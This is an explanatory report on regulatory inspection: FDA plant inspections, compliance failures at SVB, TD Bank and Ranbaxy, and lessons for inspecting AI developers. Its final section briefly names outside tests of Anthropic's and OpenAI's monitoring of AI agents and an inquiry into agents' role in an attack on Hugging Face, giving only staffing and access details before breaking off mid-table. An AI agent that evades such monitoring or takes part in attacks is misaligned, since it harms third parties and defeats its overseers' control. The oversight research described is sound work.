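In *FDA official* (Eglovitch, 2026), an FDA manager describes an inspection. Investigators typically arrive during working hours, ask for the most responsible person on site, and present their credentials and a notice of inspection, Form 482. They look at the production floor, review procedures and records, and meet with the company every day to discuss their findings. If they see problems, they leave a written list of observations, Form 483.

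The online appendices to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* reproduce some findings from medical device plants. In one, a company had changed how it dealt with suppliers that refused an audit, but staff had not opened the corrective-action file that its own procedure required for such a change. To write that finding, the investigator had to know the procedure, notice the change and look for the file. An inspector checking an AI company against its own safety framework would do much the same.

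After the visit, the FDA puts the inspection into one of three classes. "No action indicated" means any problems were insignificant. "Voluntary action indicated" means the agency leaves the company to fix the problems itself. "Official action indicated" means the problems are serious enough for the agency to act, and 13% of inspections fell into this class in 2019. The FDA can then send a warning letter, threatening further action unless the company corrects the violations promptly. It can also put a foreign plant on import alert, which allows officials to detain its products at the border. In the worst cases it asks the Justice Department to seek a fine, a seizure, an injunction or a prosecution, as it did with the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy.

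The investigator does not make these decisions alone. Miller (2024) explained in *Medical Products Inspectorates Keynote Address* that a reorganisation had moved compliance work out of the inspection office and into the centres responsible for each type of product. A second opinion is a useful safeguard, but it may rarely change the result. For inspections of clinical trials, *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes* found that reviewers kept about 97% of the "no action" ratings that the inspection office had recommended. This could mean that the investigators judged well, or that the reviewers had little evidence beyond the investigators' reports.

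### Training an investigator

All drug investigators start by inspecting plants in the United States. The FDA aims to have them working alone there within 18 months, and officials told GAO that recruits typically need two to three years before they can inspect alone abroad. Since 2022, trainees have been able to volunteer for early foreign trips with a senior investigator. Only people with foreign inspection experience can join the small cadre that specialises in this work or take a post in the agency's India or China office.

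Outsiders can enter at the junior grades or the first senior grade, depending on their education and experience, but the higher grades require experience inside the FDA. In January 2024, pay in the Washington area ranged from $55,924 for a new associate investigator to a maximum of $191,900 for the most senior investigators. Because the job involves a lot of travel, recruiters have approached former Peace Corps volunteers.

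There is some evidence that the training matters. In *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson analysed 14,162 inspections of 3,753 drug plants by 783 investigators between 1990 and 2003. They recorded which courses each investigator had taken before each visit, including the FDA's basic and advanced drug schools and a course on industrial sterilisation. They also counted each investigator's inspections in each of the previous two years, in case skills faded without practice. Both training and recent practice helped to explain inspection results. According to an early report on the research in *Pharma Manufacturing*, investigators with more training found more violations.

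Even after accounting for the plant, its products and the reason for the visit, some investigators were 30% more likely than the median investigator to impose a sanction, and others were 20% less likely. If the median investigator found serious problems in 13% of inspections, the strict ones would find them in about 17% and the lenient ones in about 10%. To test whether this was because the FDA sends its toughest investigators to its worst plants, Macher and colleagues allowed for fixed differences between the plants that the FDA inspected most often, and substantial variation remained.

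We cannot tell from their data which investigators were right, because the outcome they studied is the investigator's own finding. Investigators who cite more violations may be catching real problems that others miss, or they may be citing trivial ones. If an investigator overlooks a violation, the plant looks clean in the database. To judge the investigators, researchers need a measure of quality that does not come from them.

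### What happens when the same investigator returns

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) measured quality by product recalls, which are harder to manipulate than violation counts. It linked 4,767 FDA inspections of medical device plants to 2,863 later recalls, from 2,244 plants over seven years. Ball told Today's Medical Developments that earlier research had counted violations, which might fall because a plant had improved or because the investigator had become less strict.

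The study uses a Cox model, which estimates a plant's recall hazard, or the rate at which recalls occur at a given time after an inspection:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard t days after the inspection. Each x is a fact about the plant or the visit, such as the number of products or the inspection's rating, and each b measures how much that fact affects the hazard. For example, a b of 0.19 means the hazard is 21% higher, because e^0.19 is 1.21.

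Plants with the mildest rating had a recall hazard about a third lower than plants with the most serious one. But this difference shrank with each further visit by the same investigator, and the coefficients imply that ratings would no longer predict recalls after two or three such visits.

Whatever the rating, the recall hazard was also 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. If a plant had a 10% chance of a recall within a year of a first visit, the chance would be about 12% after the second and 15% after the third. The estimate for third visits is less certain because there were only 171, compared with 1,285 second visits.

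Siemsen suggested that managers and a returning investigator grow familiar with each other, which lets the plant relax its standards. He and his colleagues proposed that no investigator should inspect the same plant twice, or at least not twice in a row. They estimated that rotation would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, for $800,000 in extra travel, according to *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from INFORMS, the society that publishes the journal. That is $8,000 per recall prevented, a small price if familiarity really causes the recalls.

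The researchers could not assign investigators at random, so they had to rule out other causes. They checked whether the FDA was sending investigators back to plants that were already in trouble, but neither a plant's recent recalls nor its previous rating predicted repeat visits. Investigators did return more often to plants whose devices needed the FDA's most demanding form of approval, and the researchers' model controls for that. To test whether the effect arose because weaker investigators make more repeat visits, the researchers compared each investigator's repeat visits with the same person's first visits. The effect was about the same size.

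A returning investigator might also know the plant better and find defects that a newcomer would miss, which could lead to more recalls even as safety improved. In that case, returning investigators might also be expected to give more serious ratings, but they did not. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an investigator can persuade a company to recall a product without giving it a bad rating. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of quality, since a conscientious company may recall products that a careless one would leave on sale.

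The most useful result for an AI regulator, reported in the appendices, is that an inspector's repeat visits were associated with a higher recall hazard only when no colleague had inspected the plant in between. These back-to-back visits made up 73% of the 1,570 repeat visits, and each was associated with a hazard about 22% higher. A return visit after a colleague's inspection was associated with a hazard about 40% lower. Knowing a plant well therefore doesn't seem to be the problem, and one visit by somebody else may be enough to prevent complacency. Experience at other plants wasn't associated with a higher hazard either, and in one version of the model it was associated with a slightly lower one.

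That matters because an AI inspector may need months to understand one company's computer systems, which is the argument for dedicated teams. But the comparison rests on only 423 visits in which an inspector returned after a colleague's inspection, and it covers only device plants inspected between 2000 and 2006. Restaurant inspections offer some support, though the industry is very different. Jin and Lee (2014) found in *A Tale of Repetition* that inspectors new to a Florida restaurant reported 27% more violations than repeat inspectors, before any adjustment for differences between the restaurants.

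### When nobody comes for years

In March 2020, the FDA stopped most inspections because of the pandemic. *FDA Global Drug Inspections* (Cuddy, Lu and Ridley, 2023) covers the agency's drug inspections from 2012 to 2022. In 2022, foreign inspections were still 79% below their 2019 level and domestic ones 35% below, although drug production and imports had not fallen by similar amounts.

Cuddy and colleagues found that the longer a plant had gone without an inspection, the worse it complied with the rules. In normal years, the FDA first inspects the plants it considers risky, so the plants that wait longest should be the safer ones. This makes the finding more convincing for those years than a simple correlation would be.

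The pandemic years are harder to interpret. Eglovitch (2023), in *FDA’s lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says*, reports that the share of inspections leading to official action doubled between 2019 and 2021, from 14% for domestic inspections and 9% for foreign ones. The increase may partly reflect which plants the FDA chose to inspect, rather than a decline in standards. The plants it inspected during the pandemic were nearly twice as likely to have a history of problems as those it didn't.

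The percentage of inspections that end in a serious rating can be misleading. GAO's figures show that serious ratings rose from 13% of FDA drug inspections in 2019 to 30% in 2021, but the number of inspections fell from 1,671 to 365. The number of serious ratings therefore fell from about 217 to about 110. Neither the percentage nor the count measures how many bad plants there were. Similarly, if an AI office inspected only after incidents, its reports would make the industry look worse than it was and would omit the labs it never visited.

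### Why investigators leave

By March 2022, the FDA had largely resumed inspections, but in 2023 it still carried out 36% fewer than in 2019. Officials blamed a shortage of investigators. Vacancies rose from 25 in November 2021 to 51 in June 2024. Seven of the nine posts in China were empty, as were four of the seven in India.

Between October 2021 and June 2024, the agency hired 105 people into its general pool of about 230 posts and lost the same number. The new hires could not replace those who left. As of June 2024, 36% of the pool lacked the experience to inspect alone abroad, and experienced investigators were doing fewer inspections because they were training the others.

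In both 2022 and 2023, 22% of the pool left. If new recruits leave at that rate, 61% will remain after two years and 47% after three. The FDA would lose around half its recruits by the time they could work alone abroad.

Of the 105 leavers, 61% moved to other jobs in the FDA rather than to industry, 29% left the agency and 10% retired. Officials named travel as the main reason for leaving, followed by pay. According to job descriptions, investigators spend 25% to 75% of their time traveling, often alone. One investigator spent 41 hours in transit to reach an inspection in China, and another described being assaulted on a foreign trip. On a three-week trip covering three plants, the first report may be due before the investigator gets home.

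Higher pay would help but probably wouldn't be enough. At least 42% of those who moved within the FDA took a job at the same salary. The agency had plans to improve pay and training, but none that fully addressed travel, workload or time with family, because reducing travel would mean missing its inspection targets. GAO pointed out that the loss of experienced people was already causing the agency to miss those targets.

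Inspectors of AI labs would travel much less, since most frontier developers have offices in a few cities. But they could face the same workload pressure and would get more tempting job offers from the companies they inspect.

### Inspecting from a distance

During the pandemic, the FDA tried checking plants remotely. In 2021 it made nearly 600 requests for records to replace information it would normally have gathered on visits. Companies often did not know what the agency wanted, so some sent huge volumes of paper, and some investigators received the wrong documents. Everyone agreed that a phone call would have helped. But companies must answer a records request and may refuse a live video session, and officials believed that adding a live conversation would make the records request voluntary too.

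The FDA held only nine live video evaluations in three years. Their main weakness, apart from bad connections and meetings in the middle of the night, was that the company held the camera. The FDA can take action if a manager stops an investigator from photographing a machine during a visit, but not if a manager refuses to turn the camera towards the same machine on a video call. All ten current and former investigators GAO interviewed preferred to go in person, except in limited circumstances. Remote checks also took about as long as inspections, not counting travel.

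Requests for records worked better when the FDA had one narrow question for many companies. After some hand sanitisers were found to contain methanol, which is toxic, the FDA sent about 700 requests asking about manufacturers' testing. It issued warning letters or import alerts against companies that failed to reply or replied inadequately. After an incident, an AI regulator could, for instance, ask every lab for logs showing whether its own test environments had the same flaw.

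Remote inspection should work better at an AI lab than at a drug plant, because most of a lab's evidence is digital. But the lab still decides which logs to share, much as a plant manager decides where to point the camera on a video tour.

### Layoffs and surprise visits since 2025

On 1 April 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services laid off about 3,500 FDA employees. The layoffs did not include investigators but did include their support staff, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA drug inspections post workforce reductions* (2025). CBS News' *FDA planning for fewer food and drug inspections due to layoffs* reported that the inspection office lost about 170 people and that senior officials began planning for fewer routine inspections.

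The FDA cut no inspectors, as its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, said, but it dismissed everyone who handled travel, visas and security for inspectors in regions including Asia and South America. KRGV's *FDA hiring contractors to replace fired staff who supported safety inspections* describes how the agency then turned to contractors for this work. The agency also reversed about two dozen of the layoffs, mostly for people who booked foreign travel, according to CBS News. An investigator who has to arrange their own visa has less time to inspect, so capacity can fall without showing up in a count of inspectors.

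The investigators were already short-staffed. In MPR News' *FDA layoffs could compromise safety of medications made at foreign factories* (2025), two of them said that the agency needed another 100 to 200 experienced people. Eglovitch reported that by March 2026 it had just over 200 drug investigators and hoped to add about 45 within a year or so. GAO's figures imply that it had about as many in mid-2024. The whole agency had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to Bilodeau's *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (2026).

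Despite the shortage, the FDA has made more surprise visits abroad. It traditionally gave foreign plants weeks of notice, partly to arrange travel and visas, and critics complained that American plants got no such warning. In 2022 it began a pilot in India and China to compare about 250 unannounced inspections (at most 72 hours' notice) with about 250 announced at least eight weeks ahead. It paused the pilot around the time of the layoffs, but said in a May 2025 press release that it would expand unannounced foreign inspections. The agency carried out more unannounced drug inspections in the two countries in fiscal year 2026 than the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*.

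These visits need more staff because the pilot sends two investigators, for safety, where one usually went alone. Nobody yet knows how much more they find. The pilot was about 62% complete in March 2026, and even the full pilot is likely to detect only a large effect. If 13% of announced inspections led to official action, 250 inspections of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 23%.

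The FDA is also trying to save time with a pilot of one-day inspections, described in *Cyclospora outbreak followed years of declining FDA foreign inspections* (Perrone, 2026). Former officials objected that investigators can need a week or more to document serious problems. One-day visits might still be worthwhile at low-risk plants if the FDA has identified those plants correctly.

The FDA increasingly uses predictive analytics and machine learning to decide which plants to inspect, according to Reed Smith's *FDA inspections in 2025*. The law firm expects less scrutiny of low-risk plants and more of those with unusual data, but it offers no evidence that the software chooses better than officials did. When a model is trained on past inspections, a bad plant will look safe in the data if lenient investigators passed it or nobody ever inspected it. The FDA could check for this by inspecting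 a few plants at random each year and comparing the results with the model's predictions.

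## Failures of compliance and supervision in banks and drug companies

An FDA investigator may spend a week at a drug plant and not return for years. Between visits, only the company's own employees check whether it follows the rules. AI developers depend on their own staff even more, because officials have rarely inspected them. At two banks and a drug company that later got into serious trouble, insiders or hired consultants found the problems years before anyone fixed them.

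### The three lines

Large banks usually organise this checking under the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, an international professional body, set out in 2013 and revised in 2020. The model separates the people who take risks from those who challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups.

| Line | At a bank | At a frontier developer | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
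| First: business units | Lenders and traders | Teams that train and release models | Management |
| Second: risk and compliance | Staff who set limits and question the lenders | Staff who check that a launch meets the safety framework | Management, ideally with direct access to the board |
| Third: internal audit | Auditors who check the other two lines | Auditors who check that safety tests took place and were good enough | The board, usually through its audit committee |

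The last column matters because a boss controls budgets and promotions. A compliance officer who reports to the head of product will find it hard to hold back a product launch. Internal auditors report to the board because they may have to criticise the chief executive.

US prosecutors assess a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge the company, how large a fine to seek and whether to require an outside monitor. The Justice Department's guidance, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, revised in September 2024, has them ask whether the programme is well designed, whether it has enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. Good documents can go a long way towards showing that a programme is well designed. To answer the other two questions, prosecutors look at evidence such as the seniority of compliance staff, their access to data, and what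 the company did after it found misconduct.

Prosecutors normally apply this test after something has gone wrong, but an AI inspector could ask the same questions beforehand. The cases below suggest which answers to distrust.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which mainly served technology start-ups and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023. Tarullo calls it an almost textbook example of a bank that needed close supervision. It had quadrupled in size in a few years. Of its deposits, 94% were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise.

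The size of that loss is easy to estimate:

percentage loss ≈ duration × rise in interest rates

Duration measures how sensitive a bond's price is to interest rates. SVB's securities had an average duration of 6.2 years, so each one-point rise in rates cut their value by about 6.2%. In 2022, the Federal Reserve raised its main rate by three points in four meetings, though long-term rates rose less. By the end of the year, the bank's equity was $15 billion on its books but about minus $3 billion at market prices. Accounting and capital rules let SVB ignore losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, so its capital looked well above the legal minimum.

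*Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* is part of the Federal Reserve's own review of the failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVBFG was the bank's parent company). While the bank was smaller, one examiner would cover interest rates and investments, and sometimes liquidity (the bank's ability to pay out cash when customers want it), in two or three weeks. The examiners' reports on liquidity were consistently favourable. In 2021, a larger team that included specialists took over and found basic weaknesses in every part of liquidity management it reviewed. The second team applied stricter rules for large banks, but the bank's practices also fell short of guidance for banks of any size. This suggests that skilled examiners find more problems, although the second team also had more people.

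Even the stronger team paid more attention to the bank's procedures than to its cash. It criticised SVB's stress tests, limits and emergency plans, but in August 2022 it still described the bank's liquidity as sufficient. It had little basis for that conclusion, because it had already told the bank that its stress test was unreliable. The economist Kupiec (2023) testified to the Senate that virtually all the corrections supervisors requested were about processes, and none dealt with the bank's actual liquidity risk.

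The clearest warning was the bank's changes to its models. Its measure of long-term interest-rate risk had repeatedly exceeded its limit. In April 2022, SVB started to assume that depositors would leave their money in the bank for longer, which lowered the measured risk without reducing the real risk. At the end of August, its liquidity stress test showed a 30-day shortfall of about $18 billion. SVB took some steps to raise cash, but in October it also changed two of the test's assumptions, which together cut the modelled need by about $13 billion.

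The examiners knew about the October changes and planned to assess them in a 2023 review, but that was too late. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day.

The examiners had the evidence they needed, but they misjudged it and responded slowly. They had postponed a full examination of interest-rate risk to late 2023 to look at governance and liquidity first. They noticed weak governance in late 2021 but were reluctant to downgrade a bank that colleagues had rated satisfactory a few months earlier, so they gathered more evidence and did not downgrade its management until August 2022.

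SVB's second and third lines did no better. The group responsible for financial risk worked with the business instead of challenging it. Internal auditors had reported problems with the interest-rate models since December 2020 but lacked the standing to get them fixed. SVB had no chief risk officer for most of 2022.

An AI developer could face the same temptation. If a model scores above the danger threshold on a biology test, the company can add safeguards or decide that the test exaggerates the danger. The test may well be flawed, but an inspector should be suspicious if the company discovers the flaw only after the model crosses the threshold. SB 53 makes companies publish material changes to their frameworks, but a new scoring method might appear only in an internal document. Inspectors could therefore ask for a dated record of every change to a test, with the results before and after.

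### TD Bank

Many employees at TD Bank knew what was wrong, but the bank would not pay to fix it. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to offences including conspiracy to launder money and agreed to pay about $1.89 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). American banks must watch for suspicious transactions and report them. Large banks use software that applies rules called scenarios, such as flagging cash deposits above a certain amount, and staff investigate the alerts.

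The details come from the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true. Senior executives expected every department to keep its budget flat from year to year, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on its US anti-money-laundering programme in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose about 26%. Between 2014 and late 2022 it added no scenarios and removed at least nine.

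From January 2018 to April 2024, the software left 92% of transactions by number, and 74% by value, unmonitored. Those transactions were worth $18.3 trillion. An AI developer could similarly claim, truthfully, to monitor 90% of its training runs even if the other 10% used most of its computing power. An inspector should therefore ask what share of runs and what share of computing power the developer monitors.

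TD's handling of Zelle, a payment app, shows that a true statement about a bank's monitoring may reveal little about how well it works. In 2020, TD added Zelle payments to two scenarios designed for wire transfers, which flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But personal customers could move only $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days, so they would have had to use at least nine-tenths of that allowance in five days to trigger an alert. In July 2021, executives told examiners from the OCC, the national bank supervisor, that the bank had "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle, which was literally true. Examiners would have had to ask for the thresholds and compare them with the payment limit to see the problem.

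The clearest failure of enforcement was in checking whether TD had made the changes it was told to make. In 2015, the OCC told the bank to improve its monitoring of high-risk customers. TD started a project, paused it for lack of resources, revived it, and paused it again, partly because of cost. It told the OCC during the 2017, 2018 and 2019 examinations that the new monitoring scenarios were in development, but it never put them in place. This account comes from a statement of the bank's crimes, which is a poor guide to how hard the examiners pressed. Still, by 2019 they had good reason to ask for a working demonstration.

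Employees repeatedly proposed ways to close the gaps, but managers rejected or postponed them. In 2020, internal auditors found that the bank had no procedure for creating new scenarios, much as the OCC had found in 2013, and the finding was still open a year later. The boards knew about the auditors' findings, but reporting to the board did not help because it supported the policy that caused the problem. According to the plea agreement in Toronto-Dominion Bank's *6-K Current report (foreign)*, a securities filing by the parent company, the audit committee "consistently endorsed" flat spending on the programme.

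Confusion about who was responsible for what made the failures worse. The US compliance chief needed a global executive's approval for her budget and hiring. The technology team also reported to that executive, so she believed its problems were outside her control. In 2020 she regularly received reports highlighting companies that belonged to a man who laundered about $470 million through the bank. She did not read them carefully because she assumed other executives also received them, but she was the only recipient.

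Prosecutors acknowledged that parts of TD's programme looked adequate on paper. It had written policies and a qualified officer in charge. But it fell short on the Justice Department's questions about resources and practice, and the lack of resources was visible without much technical knowledge. An official could make the same comparison at an AI developer. If a company does three times as many training runs as it did two years ago with the same number of safety staff, each run gets a third as much of their attention, unless software makes up the difference.

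The plea agreement requires an independent monitor for three years. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes agency, also required an independent review of which employees were involved in the misconduct or failed to escalate it. The review could deter future managers more than the fine does, because shareholders pay the fine.

### Ranbaxy

Officials could have relied on most of what the records showed at SVB and TD, but some of the records at Ranbaxy, the Indian drug maker, were false. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies in May 2013, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013). The company paid $500 million, including $150 million for the criminal case and $350 million for civil claims.

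Several of the false statements concerned stability tests. Drug makers store samples at a set temperature and humidity and test them at fixed intervals to find out how long the drug stays effective. Ranbaxy admitted that it had done some of these tests weeks or months after the dates it gave the FDA. It had also stored samples improperly and kept selling a drug that had failed purity tests. Consultants warned the company in 2003 and 2005 about deviations in its testing, but the violations continued.

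FDA investigators documented bad manufacturing practices at two of Ranbaxy's Indian plants in 2006 and 2008, as Skadden notes. The agency banned about 30 of the company's drugs from the United States in 2008 and accused it of falsifying data in 2009, according to Business Standard. Much of the evidence came from Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy director who had overseen research information. In Associated Press' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (2013), Thakur said he went to the authorities because the company had learned of the problems and failed to correct them. His lawyer called him the original source of the information behind the government's earlier actions. The lawyer had an interest in saying so, but the government did award Thakur $48.6 million.

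This was a failure to obtain reliable evidence. Investigators can't tell from a report alone whether its date is false, so they have to compare it with another record, such as the log of the machine that did the test. An insider can tell them which log to ask for.

CBS News reported that the government did not claim the drugs had hurt anyone. The case is therefore more like a skipped AI safety test than an accident, and it shows that prosecutors can punish lies about testing without proving an injury.

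Thakur sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue companies that defraud the government and keep part of the money recovered. His award was about 14% of the civil settlement. SB 53 protects whistleblowers from retaliation but gives them no share of a fine. Even if it did, 14% of the maximum fine for a single violation would be $140,000, which may not persuade a well-paid engineer to risk a career. The False Claims Act might help if a developer lied about safety to win a federal contract, but many broken safety promises would not involve government money.

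Before the guilty plea, the government had tried to rebuild Ranbaxy's internal checks. An agreement filed in court in 2012 required the company to hire an outside expert to review its data, set up a separate office of data reliability and bring in an outside auditor, according to the Department of Justice. These measures gave more people a duty to question the records, which matters when business units have a motive to falsify them.

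### Tarullo's explanation of why supervision fails

Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor, led the Federal Reserve's work on supervision as a governor from 2009 to 2017. He expects failures like the one at SVB to recur, even under leaders who want strict supervision.

Part of his explanation is political. In good times, borrowers want loans, insured depositors feel safe, and hardly anyone lobbies for stricter supervision. In January 2006, the banking agencies proposed guidance to restrain lending on commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties objected that it would harm growth. Within a few years more than 500 banks had failed, many after heavy losses on commercial property. Customers who want the next AI model, much like those borrowers, have little reason to lobby for stricter supervision.

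An independent agency can resist some of this pressure, but the Supreme Court made independence harder to protect in June 2026. Its ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* struck down a law that had stopped presidents from freely dismissing the heads of the Federal Trade Commission. Tarullo thinks the ruling will probably extend to the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, two of the three federal bank regulators. It may not extend to the Federal Reserve.

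Expertise is also scarce. The combined assets of the five largest bank holding companies grew from about $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, while the OCC's examiner workforce grew by about 27%. Supervision also became harder, because checking a loan file is much simpler than judging whether a bank's derivatives will protect it from a change in interest rates. Tarullo doubts that the average supervisor at a large bank can detect hidden risks that the rules fail to contain. The official report on Signature Bank, which failed two days after SVB, found that its supervisory team was short of staff and relevant experience.

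Like Hsu, Tarullo thinks examiners stick to their checklists because they fear criticism. His most original argument is that an examiner who neglects the leaders' list of priorities to pursue an unlisted worry risks a reprimand that could hurt their career. Suppose the worry has a 1% chance of bringing down the bank, and pursuing it has a 20% chance of bringing a reprimand. Even if the examiner were certain to prevent the failure, pursuing the worry would help their career only if being blamed for a failed bank were more than 20 times as bad as a reprimand. Supervisors Tarullo has asked over the years gave similar reasoning, though he admits his survey was unscientific.

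He is less convinced that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job. He thinks banks would rather hire rigorous people, and he cites research that suggests the same. If he is right, an AI agency would gain less from banning its inspectors from taking industry jobs than from promoting those who find problems outside the official plan.

Leaders can also weaken supervision without changing a rule, for example by demanding more proof before they approve a formal action, and the public may never find out. A bank that thinks an examiner is too strict can complain to the examiner's superiors or to Congress, but outsiders are unlikely to notice an examiner who is too lenient.

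### How far to trust the diagnosis

Tarullo cautions readers about his own evidence. The public sees detailed records mainly when a bank fails, so it rarely learns about the failures that examiners prevented. Decisions that looked reasonable at the time look foolish once the outcome is known. Official reviews are selective, and their writers may want to protect a colleague or an office. Studies of large samples of banks suggest that supervision makes banking safer on the whole.

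He still thinks three failures among the country's largest banks within weeks suggest that supervision is not effective enough. But the failures were connected, which makes them weaker evidence than three unrelated failures would be. First Republic, the third bank, might have survived if the first two failures had not frightened its depositors.

Banks make the opposite complaint, that examiners interfere too much, and Tarullo partly agrees. Examiners may issue formal notices over small matters to show their superiors that they are working through the checklist, or insist on a "best practice" when the bank's own method works as well. Relying on a checklist can therefore lead examiners to annoy sound banks over minor issues while still missing the danger at weak ones.

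The agencies' present leaders have responded by telling examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on processes. SVB's examiners did spend too much time on processes, but an examiner who looked only at the standard financial measures could also have missed the danger, because the bank's reported capital looked healthy until the end. The altered models, the missing risk officer and the weak internal audit were all process problems, and they were good warnings. The examiners treated them as paperwork to improve by next year, when they should have asked what the problems meant for the bank's finances.

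AI inspectors will face the same choice. An agency that checks only processes might praise a developer's well-run testing committee while a dangerous model passes a weak test, and one that checks only results might see no incidents and conclude that there is no danger. Inspectors would do better to treat a bad process as a reason to test the model themselves.

### Whether compliance programmes change conduct

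These cases became famous because the programmes failed, so they can't show how programmes usually perform. Parker and Nielsen studied that question in *Corporate Compliance Systems* (2009), using a survey of 999 large Australian businesses about their compliance with competition and consumer law. Formal elements such as manuals and training made some difference to how businesses managed compliance, but managers' commitment, oversight and resources mattered at least as much. The businesses described their own behaviour, which probably made them look better than they were.

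Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash reviewed research from several industries in *Compliance Management Systems* (2021). Firms with certain kinds of system had fewer violations and managed risks better, but the effects were modest. Some of that difference may arise because companies that already want to obey the law are more likely to build good systems. Coglianese and Nash concluded that large organisations also need the right attitudes among managers, a supportive culture and suitable information technology.

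The evidence from AI companies is thinner than the number of studies suggests. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on responsible AI, a broad field that includes fairness, privacy and safety. Awareness had grown, the work had become more professional, and companies had adopted more guidelines and toolkits, but staff often lacked the training, expertise and organisational support to use them well.

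That pattern is consistent with symbolic compliance but does not prove it, because a company sincerely trying to improve could look the same in its early years. Most of the studies rely on staff interviews, and only two of the 161 ran controlled experiments, so they provide more evidence about what employees experience than about whether products became safer. Deng and colleagues want future research to follow companies over time and test whether tools work in real projects. They also want regulators to value substantive accountability above procedural compliance.

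### Internal audit at AI developers

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Jonas Schuett argues that these companies should copy the third line, internal audit, from older industries. He thinks internal auditors could find ineffective risk management, give the board a more accurate picture of the company's risks, and act as a contact for whistleblowers. He accepts that this might not be enough, but considers it an obvious first step.

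Schuett's proposal is sensible and costs little compared with training a frontier model. But the three cases suggest that finding problems is easier than getting people to act on them. SVB's auditors found faults in the interest-rate models, and TD's auditors found the gap in monitoring. TD's boards were already fairly well informed. Ranbaxy's management had heard the warnings, but Thakur still had to go to the government. An auditor will not change much if they can only report a problem to people who have chosen to tolerate it.

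The internal checking team and board committee in the White House accord resemble a third line, but regular reports to TD's audit committee did not prevent the bank's compliance failures. A developer's committee would have more influence if it controlled the team's budget and chose its leader. It would also need at least one member who could tell a serious technical finding from a minor one.

The auditors would need technical expertise. An auditor who knows only general audit methods could confirm that the developer ran a biology test on the right model before the release date, but judging whether the test was hard enough takes someone who has built such tests. Most of those people work for the teams under audit. Borrowing them for a few months would supply the skill, but they would be judging colleagues they expected to rejoin. The developer could reduce this problem by borrowing specialists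 from another company or a research group, if it could protect its secrets.

Regulators could make internal audits more useful by asking what happened to the findings. Twice a year, each developer might submit a list of every serious finding that had stayed open for more than six months and explain why. At TD Bank in 2021, the list would have included a gap that federal examiners had described eight years earlier. Some auditors might avoid recording awkward findings if they knew an official would read them, so the regulator should be more lenient about a long list than a suspiciously short one. Companies could also mark findings as closed without fixing them, as TD nearly did with Zelle, so inspectors would need to retest some of the closed ones.

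## The first outside inspections of AI labs

By the end of 2025, most AI developers had not promised to have internal auditors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published frameworks of twelve companies, and seven of them scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Outsiders can learn what a company has promised from its documents, but they have to inspect the company to find out what it does.

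### Scoring the documents

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they published the passage they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can identify exactly where it disagrees.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would score 54%, so the newness of the field may not fully explain the low scores. Governance had the most room for improvement, with a median of 20%, while the best practices already used in the industry would earn 75%. This may be because companies can copy audits and board oversight from older industries, while some methods of analysing AI risk don't exist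 yet.

The wording of the frameworks would make SB 53 harder to enforce. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, so an enforcer can't easily show that a company broke its commitment. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

These scores measure what companies wrote. A high-scoring company could be ignoring its framework, and a low-scoring one could be careful but reluctant to make written promises that SB 53 would make enforceable. Stelling and colleagues also recorded whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. The scoring took judgement, and the criteria came from a risk management framework that SaferAI's own staff had helped write.

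### Three exercises inside the labs

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research are nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI. In 2026 their staff carried out three exercises inside AI companies. METR (2026) describes a test of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an inquiry at OpenAI into the July attack on Hugging Face. At about the same time, Rein and Kaufman tested OpenAI's monitoring.

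| | Anthropic's monitoring | The Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One from METR | Two from METR, one from Redwood | One from METR, one from Redwood |
| Time | Three weeks, reported in March 2026 | Six days over three visits, 29 July to 16 August | Three weeks, 21 July to 11 August |
| Access | Internal systems and information; staff to answer questions | About 1,300 records of agents' work; the agents' messages; nine researchers | Code, monitor settings and internal documents; about a dozen staff |
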